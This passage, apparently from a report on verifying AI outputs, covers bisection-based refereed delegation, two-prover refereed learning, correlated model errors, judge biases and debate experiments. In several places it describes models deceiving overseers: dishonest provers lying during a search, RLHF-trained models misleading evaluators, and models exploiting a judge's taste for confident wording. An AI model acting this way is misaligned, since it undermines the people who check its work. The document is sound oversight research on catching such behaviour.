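For example, each of the financial reports might keep a running total after every unit. Both totals would start at zero, but one would end at €412 million and the other at €398 million.

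| Round | The judge compares the totals after unit | Do they match? | Units that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | yes | 101–200 |
| 2 | 150 | no | 101–150 |
| 3 | 125 | yes | 126–150 |
| 4 | 137 | no | 126–137 |
| 5 | 131 | yes | 132–137 |
| 6 | 134 | yes | 135–137 |
| 7 | 135 | yes | 136–137 |
| 8 | 136 | yes | 137 |

Eight rounds are enough for any calculation of up to 256 steps. Doubling the number of steps adds one round, so a million steps take 20.

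A dishonest server can't avoid being caught by lying during the search. If it gives the correct state at the halfway point, one of its later steps must be wrong, because its final state is wrong. If it gives an incorrect state there, one of its earlier steps must be wrong, because it started from a correct state. The half the referee keeps always contains a wrong step, so the search ends at a single wrong step.

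The search may not find the first difference. If the reports diverge at unit 40 and agree again by unit 60, the totals after unit 100 match and the judge never looks at the earlier units. This doesn't harm the verdict on a computation with fixed rules, because at least one party has made a mistake at any step where agreement turns into disagreement.

A state can be as large as a computer's whole memory, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same one. To settle the last step, the referee needs only the few parts of the state that the step uses. The servers therefore compute each hash with a Merkle tree. They hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a state with a million entries, a server sends the entry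 and 20 other hashes, which the referee uses to recompute the path from the entry to the top.

The servers still have to do the whole calculation. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, tested a version for blockchains, shared records on which computation is expensive because every participating computer repeats it. One test used a household electricity billing program that ran for about 10.2 billion instructions. Halving a run of that length down to one instruction takes 34 rounds. An honest participant beat 300 dishonest ones, which altered the data or the results at various points, and the referee had very little work to do. A single dispute took about eight minutes.

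When several parties submit the correct answer, a dishonest one among them can defend it badly on purpose so that it loses. Nehab and Teixeira therefore make every party commit at the start to the entire sequence of states, with one hash that covers all of them. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains that a party that has done this can no longer lie during the search, so anyone can defend any claim. The analyst can take the same precaution by collecting all the subtotals from both AI systems before telling either where the reports conflict. Otherwise a system could make up intermediate figures to fit her questions.

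### What the referee has to be able to rely on

Nehab and colleagues require that the referee and the parties agree on an initial state and on a deterministic rule that turns each state into the next, and that at least one party be honest. The parties must also record their intermediate states or be able to reproduce them.

Meeting these conditions can take a lot of work in machine learning. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a client to check whether outside companies have trained a neural network correctly. Here a state contains the network's adjustable numbers, which can take up many gigabytes. Hashing it after every training step would take a lot of computation, so the companies record hashes only at intervals. When two companies disagree, they repeat the training in the first interval whose end states differ, this time recording hashes at shorter intervals.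 They continue in this way until they reach a single training step. If they record 20 states in each round, each company repeats less than 6% of the training.

The referee then searches inside that training step for the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which the companies differ. They may have chosen different operations, used different inputs or obtained different results from the same inputs. The referee can settle a dispute about the operation by checking the specification, and a dispute about an input by tracing where it came from. Only a dispute about the result requires running the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. An analyst can sort differences the same way, because a conflict over which rule applies or which ledger to use doesn't require recalculation.

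Arun and colleagues replace halving with a simpler method. Each company sends all its hashes for a level at once, because there are fewer than 100. If both reports print their running totals, the analyst can do the same by reading down the two columns. Halving saves time when each intermediate state takes effort to obtain or compare.

Determinism was the harder condition to meet. Computers round the results of most additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics chips add numbers in different orders. Two honest companies could therefore disagree at almost every step. The researchers wrote software that fixes the order, which made training a language model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer on one high-end chip and 374% longer on a smaller one. They still expect the whole method to require less than ten times the original computation, while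 a cryptographic proof of correctness requires at least 10,000 times as much.

The referee can't check the condition that at least one company is honest. If all the companies are dishonest, the procedure eliminates all but one and accepts that company's wrong output. If they all return the same wrong output, the referee has no dispute to investigate.

### Choosing the better of two models

Some pairs of candidates have no common sequence of steps to search. For example, two AI models that predict how proteins interact may work in entirely different ways, and finding out which prediction is right can take an expensive laboratory experiment. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study how a learner with few resources can choose the better of two such models with help from two powerful helpers, called provers. At least one prover is honest, but the learner doesn't know which.

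Each input is a string of d bits, so there are 2^d inputs. In the simplest case all inputs count equally, and a model's loss is the share of inputs on which it is wrong. The learner's goal is to choose a model whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better model's loss. If the better model is wrong on 100 inputs and ε is 0.1, the chosen model may be wrong on at most 110.

The learner can't tell which model is better from inputs on which they agree, because both are right or both are wrong. It needs a random sample of the inputs on which they differ. The sample size depends on ε and on the acceptable risk of a wrong choice, but not on the total number of inputs. Finding such a sample is the difficult part. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit inputs, and if the models differ on 1,000 of them, the learner has to try about 1.1 billion random inputs to find one difference.

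The provers help with this search by first establishing how many inputs the models differ on, in a way that exposes lies. Suppose there are eight inputs and the models differ on three, one in the first half and two in the second. A lying prover claims there are four differences and, when required to split them between the halves, claims two in each. The honest prover points to the first half as false. The liar then claims one difference in each of that half's two quarters, and the honest prover points to the first quarter, which has none. The liar assigns its remaining difference to the first input. The learner runs both models on that input and sees that they agree, which exposes the lie after three rounds. As in bisection, a false total must have a false part, and someone who knows the truth can always point to it. For 1.1 trillion inputs, the process takes 40 rounds.

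To draw a random member of the disagreement set, the learner puts the set in a fixed order, picks a random position, say the 617th, and asks the provers for the input there. To check the reply, the learner has them count the members that come before that input, again in a way that exposes lies. If there are 616, the input is the right one.

The learner then needs the true answer for every input in the sample. Both provers look up the answers, and the learner accepts what they report as long as they agree. The first time they disagree, the learner looks up that one answer, finds out which prover is lying and relies on the other from then on. The learner therefore looks up at most one answer itself. Canetti and colleagues report that with a single prover, the learner would have to look up the true answer for almost all inputs to make a comparably good choice, because nobody would contradict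 a false count or a false answer.

The honesty assumption applies to the helpers, not the candidates. The guarantee holds even if both models are wrong on many inputs, but it covers only which one is better. If one model is wrong on 40% of inputs and the other on 60%, a learner who sets ε to 0.1 will very probably choose the first, even though it may be useless.

If errors differ in size, a random sample from the disagreement set could miss the one input where a model is disastrously wrong. The researchers therefore sample inputs more often where the models' predictions are further apart. The guarantee is weaker, since the chosen model's loss can be up to 3 + ε times the better model's. For a report, this suggests starting with the differences that could change the result most.

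### The work that the helpers still have to do

Even when the learner has little work to do, the provers can have an enormous amount, because they have to know where the two models differ. Suppose each model outputs 1 for a single secret d-bit input and 0 for all others, and one of the models is always right. To tell which, someone has to find one of the two secret inputs. With access only to the models' outputs, this takes a number of attempts proportional to 2^d, or hundreds of billions when d is 40.

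The problem remains even if the provers can read the models' code. Suppose one program always outputs 0 and another outputs 1 exactly when its input satisfies a given logical formula. To determine whether the programs ever differ, a prover must determine whether any input satisfies the formula, which computer scientists believe takes exponential time in the worst case. Canetti and colleagues prove that the task they study is at least as hard as such problems, so if that belief is right, any general method for the provers also takes exponential time in the worst case.

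The provers have much less work to do if the models have a known, simple structure. In one such case, each model depends on only a few bits, and everyone knows which ones. If there are 1,024 bits and each model uses ten of them, the provers need to consider at most 2^20 combinations, about a million, instead of 2^1,024. The work also shrinks if the learner accepts a small fixed error, such as one percentage point, in addition to the factor of 1 + ε. Ordinary random samples are then enough, because the learner can ignore differences too rare to matter by that standard. This helps little in finding one decisive flaw, because the flaw may be one of those rare differences.

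Refereed delegation works only when the calculation is fully specified and deterministic and the referee can read its inputs. It cannot replace this procedure, because here the models may be black boxes and there are too many inputs to read.

### Which conditions reports, proofs and programs meet

Most outputs that people want to judge meet some of the conditions for a cheap search.

| | Common start | Comparable intermediate states | A rule for settling one step |
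|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | If both use the same accounts | Subtotals, if both use the same structure | For arithmetic, but not always for accounting judgements |
| Proofs | The same statement and definitions | Only if both take a similar route | For formal proofs; otherwise an expert has to decide |
| Programs | The same input | If one is an edited version of the other, or both use the same algorithm | For running the code, but not for what it should do |

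None of them comes with a guarantee that at least one candidate is right.

Reports with subtotals come closest to the ideal. When two reports start from different accounts, such as a draft and a final version, nearly every figure may differ even though both authors calculated correctly. The analyst should then settle which version to use before she looks at any later difference. Rounding causes a different problem, similar to the one with graphics chips. She can ignore differences below a certain size, but many of them in the same direction can add up, like the 40 small overestimates in the section on critics, which is one reason to check whether the settled differences explain the whole gap.

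She can make the search easier by asking for both reports to use the same format, list of subsidiaries and version of the accounts, and to give a subtotal for each subsidiary. This takes the authors little extra effort and saves her most of the work of matching up the two reports.

If one mathematical text claims to prove a statement and another claims to refute it, their disagreement can help a judge choose between them. Suppose one says that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0, and the other offers n = 40 as a counterexample. The judge calculates 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and rejects the proof without reading it. She can also find the faulty step by following n = 40 through the proof until a claim about it is false. But if both texts offer proofs of the same statement by different routes, their steps may have nothing in common. Comparing them then doesn't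 show her where to look for an error, so she has to check at least one of the proofs in full.

The judge can compare two programs by their outputs on the same input, even if their code has nothing in common. Suppose two programs compute the group's revenue, and only one of them removes internal sales. They give the same total for every ledger without an internal sale, so the judge needs a ledger that contains one. If one ledger in 1,000 does, random testing takes 1,000 attempts on average to find a difference. A critic who reads the code and notices the missing rule could supply such a ledger at once. The judge would then have two different totals for one small ledger and could work out the correct one by hand if she knows the rule about internal sales.

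## When comparing two outputs misleads or saves nothing

If both financial reports had counted the €14 million sale as revenue, their totals would have matched and the analyst would have had no reason to look at unit 137. A comparison reveals a flaw only if one output has it and the other doesn't. If 40% of the decisive flaws in one report also appear in the other, comparing the two can reveal at most 60% of them, however carefully the analyst checks the differences.

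### Flaws that both outputs share

Zhang and colleagues' tests for *VeriHarness* show how common shared flaws can be. When Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, all the attempts agreed on 917 claims and differed on 775. The agreed value was wrong on 34% of the agreed claims. At least one attempt was right on 74% of the disputed claims, but the most frequent value was right on only 47%, so following the majority throws away many right answers. Even a judge who always picked the best of the ten versions for each claim would therefore be wrong on about 30% of all claims, and most of those errors would be in values on which the attempts agreed.

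An analyst with only two reports would see more agreement than this, because some conflicts appear only in the third or tenth attempt. The extra agreed claims would be less reliable, since they come from the disputed group, where the most common value was wrong more often than right.

She can't tell from the reports themselves whether they share a flaw. A shared flaw is more likely if they have a common origin, for example if the same model wrote both, or if both started from the same draft or the same ambiguous instruction.

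The remedy in *VeriHarness* is a separate search for errors in agreed claims. The model that produced the attempts also checks them, with access to the source files. In one session it settles the disputed claims. In another, the "consensus challenger", it looks for ways in which the agreed claims could be wrong:

- it recalculates values from the raw data and compares their labels with the source, which is how it can find dollars in place of euros;
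- it checks whether every attempt used the wrong file, period or definition;
- it compares the attempts with the task description to find requirements that all of them left out.

A library of written checks suggests what to verify, such as whether a workbook stores deductions as negative numbers. A third session reviews the findings, chooses an attempt and corrects it. The correction is essential when the attempts share an error, because choosing a different attempt can't remove it.

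With Opus 4.8, a single attempt scored an average of 49.6 across five benchmarks. The average rose to 54.3 when the system only settled disagreements between attempts, 52.6 when it only challenged claims the attempts agreed on, and 56.1 when it did both. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that could choose an attempt but not correct it. On professional tasks where the attempts differed, its choice scored 6.1 points above the average attempt. Where all ten attempts gave the same answer, the gain was 0.6 points.

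The challenger never rejected an agreed claim that was right, but it approved some that were wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed the error in a later step. Adding up the subsidiary's invoices again would miss the internal sale in the same way. When the researchers let the model write new checks based on its failures, it twice added a warning that a matching recalculation does not confirm a shared value. They do not report what share of the shared errors the challenger caught.

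Checking the ten attempts and choosing one cost $3.92 per task with Opus 4.8, and applying the corrections cost about three times as much. Generating each set of ten cost roughly $40, based on the project's total of over $100,000 for about 26,000 attempts. The analyst can check more cheaply for the flaw she most expects, double counting, by comparing internal sales with the buyers' accounts. This reveals the flaw whether or not the reports agree.

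### How often models make the same mistakes

Models can fail on the same questions, which makes it more likely that both outputs are wrong. If they also give the same wrong answer, a judge won't find the error by comparing the outputs.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate, from 0 (independent) to 1 (the models always fail together). The correlation was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters.

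Extra attempts are less useful than they seem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Models that are wrong together often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly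 chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

These figures probably overstate how often two long reports would reach the same wrong total, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. But models also share conventions that lead to the same error in open-ended answers. Liu found cases where every model gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one. When four models from different families agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight candidates agreed on the answer to a medical question, that answer was wrong 13–22% of the time on three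 standard benchmarks and 79% of the time on a much harder one.

Using a different model for the second output helps, but a correlation of 0.47 is far from independence. Outside evidence can expose some of the remaining errors. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that when models were shown retrieved evidence against their unanimous answers and asked again, they changed 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones. Just telling the models to argue the opposite changed none of 746 answers. Suppose 20 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence changes 20% of those and 4% of the right ones. About seven answers would change, four of them originally wrong, and the other 16 wrong answers would stay the same.

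A second model can also check an answer by reading it once and measuring how probable its words are. A low probability suggests an error, and this takes less computation than generating another answer to compare. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.73 for this signal on general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The tests used small models and mostly short answers. The signal also can't help with a misconception that both models share, because both would assign the wrong answer a high probability.

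### When both outputs are wrong

In the earlier example, 37% of 200-unit outputs are sound. If two such outputs have independent errors, exactly one is sound in 2 × 0.37 × 0.63 = 46.6% of pairs, and both are flawed in 0.63² = 39.7%. So even with independent errors, premise 5 fails in more than half of all pairs.

More generally, let p be the base rate of sound outputs and r the correlation between the errors. The chance that exactly one output is sound is then

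2p(1 − p)(1 − r),

and the chance that both are flawed is

(1 − p)² + rp(1 − p).

The table uses Liu's correlations for models from different families and for one model used twice. He measured them on short answers, so they are only a guide for long reports.

| Correlation of errors | Both sound | Exactly one sound | Both flawed | Chosen output sound, if the judge compares perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
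| 0 | 13.7% | 46.6% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| 0.47 | 24.6% | 24.7% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| 0.68 | 29.5% | 14.9% | 55.5% | 44.5% |

An output picked at random is sound 37% of the time. A perfect comparison of two outputs raises that by 23 percentage points if their errors are independent, by 12 if two different models wrote them, and by only 7 or 8 if one model wrote both.

If two reports give different totals, they cannot both be sound. Suppose the correlation is 0.47 and a flawed report always gives a wrong total. If two flawed reports never give the same wrong total, exactly one report is sound in only 33% of conflicts, and both are flawed in the rest. If two flawed reports give the same wrong total 60% of the time, as in the multiple-choice data, the 33% rises to 55%, but matching totals would then be wrong more often than right.

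The analyst can tell that both reports are flawed if the evidence contradicts both versions of a disputed unit, or if each report is wrong on a different unit. In a forced choice, she still has to pick one.

Allowing a tie does not solve this problem. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* describes a system in which several model judges compare two candidates and may state no preference, since both may be equally right or equally wrong. If all the judges abstain, the system picks a candidate at random, so when both are wrong, a wrong one still advances.

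Model judges also rarely declare a tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score 85–93% of the time when they rated them separately, but called a tie only 2–7% of the time when they compared them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two small OpenAI models. When the models scored two sets of answers separately, the scores showed no significant difference. The models still picked winners when they compared the answers directly, and on many questions the winner changed when they judged again.

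A better remedy is to check the winner on its own, with the option to reject it. Reading the whole winning report takes the analyst up to ten hours, and the comparison has only raised the chance that she can accept it from 37% to about 49%. Checking a critic's objections instead would take her about an hour. If she and the critic together catch 80% of flawed reports and never reject a sound one, as in the earlier example, 83% of the winners they accept will be sound, compared with 75% of the reports they would accept without a comparison. This assumes that flaws that survive the comparison are no harder to catch than others.

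### Outputs that take different routes

Comparison is easiest when the outputs share most of their steps. In the problem from *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, the task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. Both solutions list the same forbidden pairs and find the same eight arrangements with the 7 fixed in place. One answers 8, while the other multiplies by the 7's seven possible positions and answers 56. The judge only has to decide whether rotations count as different, which they do under the problem's rules.

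When two proofs have no step in common, the judge still has to search for the flaw. Suppose each proof has 200 units and exactly one contains a decisive flaw. The judge can pick one proof and read until she finds the flaw or reaches the end. Either way, she then knows which proof is right, after reading about 150 units on average. Alternating between the proofs would take about 200, because half of what she read would be from the sound one.

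If both proofs may be flawed, a reader who rejects one learns nothing about the other. If she starts with a flawed proof and the other is sound, she reads about 300 units before she can accept the sound one. At three minutes per unit, that takes 15 hours, compared with ten for checking only the sound proof.

She can notice this problem early, when she tries to match the units and finds that most have no counterpart. She would then do better to stop comparing and either give one proof to a critic or look for a test that applies to both, such as a special case whose answer she can calculate. She could also have a model rewrite one proof to follow the other's structure, but she would have to check the result against the original.

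The judge can still compare programs by their outputs if she has inputs that make the programs behave differently. Liu ran programs written by several models on the same inputs from the coding benchmark HumanEval+. When all the programs gave identical outputs, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed.

Two reports from the same model on the same template are easy to compare but likely to share errors. Using a different method or model for the second report makes shared errors less likely, but the judge may have to do much more work to find the source of a conflict. If she has time for only a quick comparison, agreement between different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one model.

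### Differences that outweigh a small flaw

When the judge compares whole outputs, differences in length, tone and order can distract her from a decisive flaw in one unit. In the earlier model, a judge who compares two 200-unit outputs without knowing where they differ is right about 74% of the time. If better writing makes the flawed output look better by 0.9 units of her noise, her accuracy falls to 50%. If she compares only the two versions of unit 137, the same advantage lowers her accuracy from 98% to 92%.

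Tripathi and colleagues tested how model judges react to such advantages. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, use more words or flatter the reader. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and in 9% when they scored each answer separately. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and the judges were open-weight models that are now old.

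*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had already reported that comparison amplifies model judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers. The paper's remedy was to have the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This improved the judge's accuracy on a benchmark designed to mislead judges, but required two more analyses for each pair.

Fluency can also mislead a judge. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a right answer in one language and a wrong answer in another. Most models favoured the English answer whether or not it was right. One judge, studied more closely, slightly favoured answers with more predictable wording, but it still favoured English when the answers were equally predictable.

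A model can learn to exploit these preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training models to please human evaluators can make them more persuasive without making their answers more correct. If a model is trained on a judge's choices between outputs, a confident tone may earn the same reward as a correct figure.

Comparing two answers directly sometimes works better than scoring them separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge used only about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, so many answers tied. When it compared 3,662 tied pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them, and 78.5% of those picks were right. But every pair contained a better answer, so the result does not show how the judge would behave if both answers were equally bad.

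A simple way to detect the influence of order is to ask for the comparison twice, swapping the outputs the second time. If the verdict changes, order probably mattered more than content. This doubles the number of judgements, and it can't detect a preference for length or confidence, because the same output is longer or more confident in either order.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On one benchmark the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is roughly

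n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which gives 1.4 for these three. Adding five weaker judges to a group of six leading models raised this figure from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker ones made different mistakes. Yet the majority verdict of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading models alone.

The analyst can protect herself best by requiring the judge to support every verdict with a unit on which the preferred report is right and the other is wrong. If the judge can't name one, the preference may come from style. Checking the named unit takes her a few minutes. She can also ask for both reports in the same template, without statements of confidence, which removes many distracting differences.

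### Right results with wrong steps

Two outputs can give the same correct result even if one reaches it by a mistake. Suppose two solutions simplify 16/64 to 1/4. One divides both numbers by 16, and the other strikes out the two sixes. A judge who compares only the results sees no difference, but striking out the shared digit would also turn 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong.

In multiple-choice tests, a model can get the right answer by luck. If it reasons correctly on 60% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 70% right, and one in seven of its right answers is a guess. A lucky guess is much less likely when the answer is a sum of money, but two errors can still cancel out.

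If only the final answer matters, the judge may lose little by ignoring the steps. Liu's method chooses the answer on which several models agree, without looking at their reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems it chose correctly 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the best of four trained verifiers that read the full reasoning. The difference is small enough to be chance. But the test counted a right answer as a success even if the steps were wrong, so it did not measure how well the method would serve someone who relies on those steps.

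An analyst who will reuse the report's figures for single subsidiaries therefore needs the slower comparison of all 200 pairs. If she wants to reuse the method next year, she can test it on old accounts with known results, including some with internal sales, just as testing the false rule for fractions on 13/34 shows that it fails. Neither check catches an error that both reports make in an explanation if it doesn't affect any figure, such as citing the wrong accounting rule. To find that, she has to read the explanations and look up the rules herself, or have a critic do so.

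## Testing judges with fixed options or with one open output

Many experiments on AI-assisted judging use a forced choice. Researchers give the judge two answers to a question, exactly one of which is right, and count how often she picks the right one. An analyst with a single report, or with two reports that may both be wrong, has a harder task, so she may do much worse than the judges in these experiments.

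### What fixed options tell a judge

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a two-option question about a science-fiction story in which an alien ship has captured a group of people. The judge has to decide whether the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Since the options differ only in who will receive the captives, the judge knows what to look up. If she had only the second answer, she would also have to ask whether the captives' condition matters to the ship, and whether delivering them is its main concern at all.

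She also knows that one option is right. Once she learns that the story never mentions bounty hunters, she can choose the first option without looking for evidence that supports it.

Even if she learns nothing, she will be right half the time. Suppose she can settle a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Her accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)/2,

so k = 2A − 1. With an accuracy of 84%, she could settle 68% of the questions, and with 60% only 20%.

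When a judge has to accept or reject a single output, the score she can get by guessing depends on how many of the outputs are flawed. If 90% are sound, she can score 90% by accepting all of them, including every flawed one. Even when half are flawed, single-output scores are not directly comparable to forced-choice scores. By the d' formulas given earlier, a judge who scores 84% in a forced choice would score about 76% on single outputs.

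### Debates about a text the judge could not read

Several experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for one option each and quoted up to three passages from a story of about 5,000 words. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the options. They were given the story alone, the story and the quoted passages, or the story, the passages and the arguments.

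The workers were most accurate when they saw the passages without the arguments, and least accurate when they saw only the story. The passages also reduced their median answering time from 69 seconds to 54. Clicking on a passage took a worker to its place in the story. Knowing where to look therefore seems to have helped, while the arguments did not clearly help.

In the two-turn experiment, counter-arguments did not help either. The judges could abstain, and the scoring at first made this the better choice unless they were at least 60% sure. With the story and the quoted passages, they answered 75% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, and abstained on 8%. Raising the threshold to 75% increased abstentions to 23% and reduced wrong answers to 14%, but it also reduced correct answers to 63%, so the judges gave up more than three correct answers for each error they avoided. Abstaining only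 expressed doubt about which option was right. The judges could not answer that both were wrong, although one option was always right on these questions.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the judge see only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which could reveal about 1.8% of it per round. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which a single expert argues for one of the two options, and that option is wrong half the time. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. With GPT-4 as the expert, they found no difference between debate and consultancy.

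In 46% of the judges' errors after human debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of their errors after human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to miss less and more skilled consultants to obscure evidence more effectively.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as experts. They made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a preference model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

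*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) applied the method to factual claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

| Experiment | Judges | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, model experts | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
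| Khan and colleagues, model experts | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

By the formula for guessing, participants in Khan and colleagues' experiment could work out the answers to 20% of the questions without help and 76% after a debate.

In the QuALITY experiments, the candidate answers were short and the long text was the evidence, so the judges did not have to find a flaw in a long output. When the judge can't read that text, a debate may help mainly because the debaters supply quotations from it.

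*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* separates this effect from better judgement. The researchers used nine two-option tasks with 128 questions each. On three of them, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Debate helped the judge on these tasks, but no more than letting it read the article did. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

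Two of these tasks are closer to finding a flaw in a single output. One uses model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, and the other uses wrong answers that are altered versions of the right ones. But the solutions are short, and the judge still knows that one of the two options is right.

### One answer to accept or reject

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out that someone who uses an AI system often has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer, like a judge in a consultancy. The older consultancy experiments are an imperfect guide to this situation because their judges saw two options and the consultant had to defend the wrong one half the time. In ordinary use, a model defends its own answer, which may be right far more than half the time.

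*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested consultants who could choose which option to defend. Judges were as likely to believe a consultant who chose the wrong option as one who chose the right one. When a second model had to argue against the choice, judges believed wrong choices much less often and right ones slightly less often.

Elasky and colleagues had judges assess single answers, instead of choosing between two, on 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles that a computer could mark. A puzzle solution had to match the correct grid exactly, so one wrong square made the whole solution wrong.

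Their use of macro-F1 instead of accuracy greatly lowers the score of a judge that never rejects anything. One of their models, Qwen3.5-122B, solved 74% of the programming tasks. If its answers in the experiment were equally good, a judge that accepted all of them would have an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

Elasky and colleagues also report false acceptance and false rejection separately. Where a critic helped, it reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points. When the verdicts serve as rewards in training, false acceptance is the more harmful error because it rewards the author for flawed reasoning, while false rejection only withholds a reward. The distinction also matters to the analyst, because accepting a wrong revenue figure could cost her firm far more than rechecking a sound report.

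To show how much weaker the judge was than the author, the researchers had both models solve the problems alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles, for instance, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Reporting both figures makes it easier to tell whether the judge could have produced the answer it was checking.

### Whether the judge found the right flaw

A judge can reject a flawed output by mistaking a correct part for an error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five groups of data for detecting such cases. They contain sound and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, experts recorded where the error was or what was wrong.

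The researchers asked models to decide whether a solution was correct and to name the error if it was not. For flawed solutions, another model checked whether the named error matched the one experts had recorded. The researchers scored the verdicts by F1, with correct solutions as the positive class. If half the solutions are flawed, a judge that accepts every solution gets an F1 of 0.67.

| Dataset | Sound / flawed items | Best F1 for verdicts | Best rate of naming the recorded error |
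|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 62 / 160 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 191 / 191 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | 95 / 95 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Meta Python650 (arguments about programs) | 316 / 613 | 0.97 | 77% |

On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as Claude Opus 4's, but it named the recorded error less often. An experiment that scored only verdicts would not have shown this difference.

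The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, and the human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some of these items may have no single right answer.

Other parts of the collection have a label for every sentence of a solution. The surgery set, for example, has 2,282 labelled sentences in 212 solutions. An experimenter can use such labels to measure a judge's hit rate and false alarm rate per unit, and then test whether the formulas for longer outputs predict the judge's verdicts. But these solutions have only 10 to 13 sentences, so they can't show what happens at 200 units.

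Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that many of their flaws are artificial. Experts wrote some, and models added others on request. These flaws may differ in kind from the errors of a model that tries to deceive its judge.

### High accuracy without any checking

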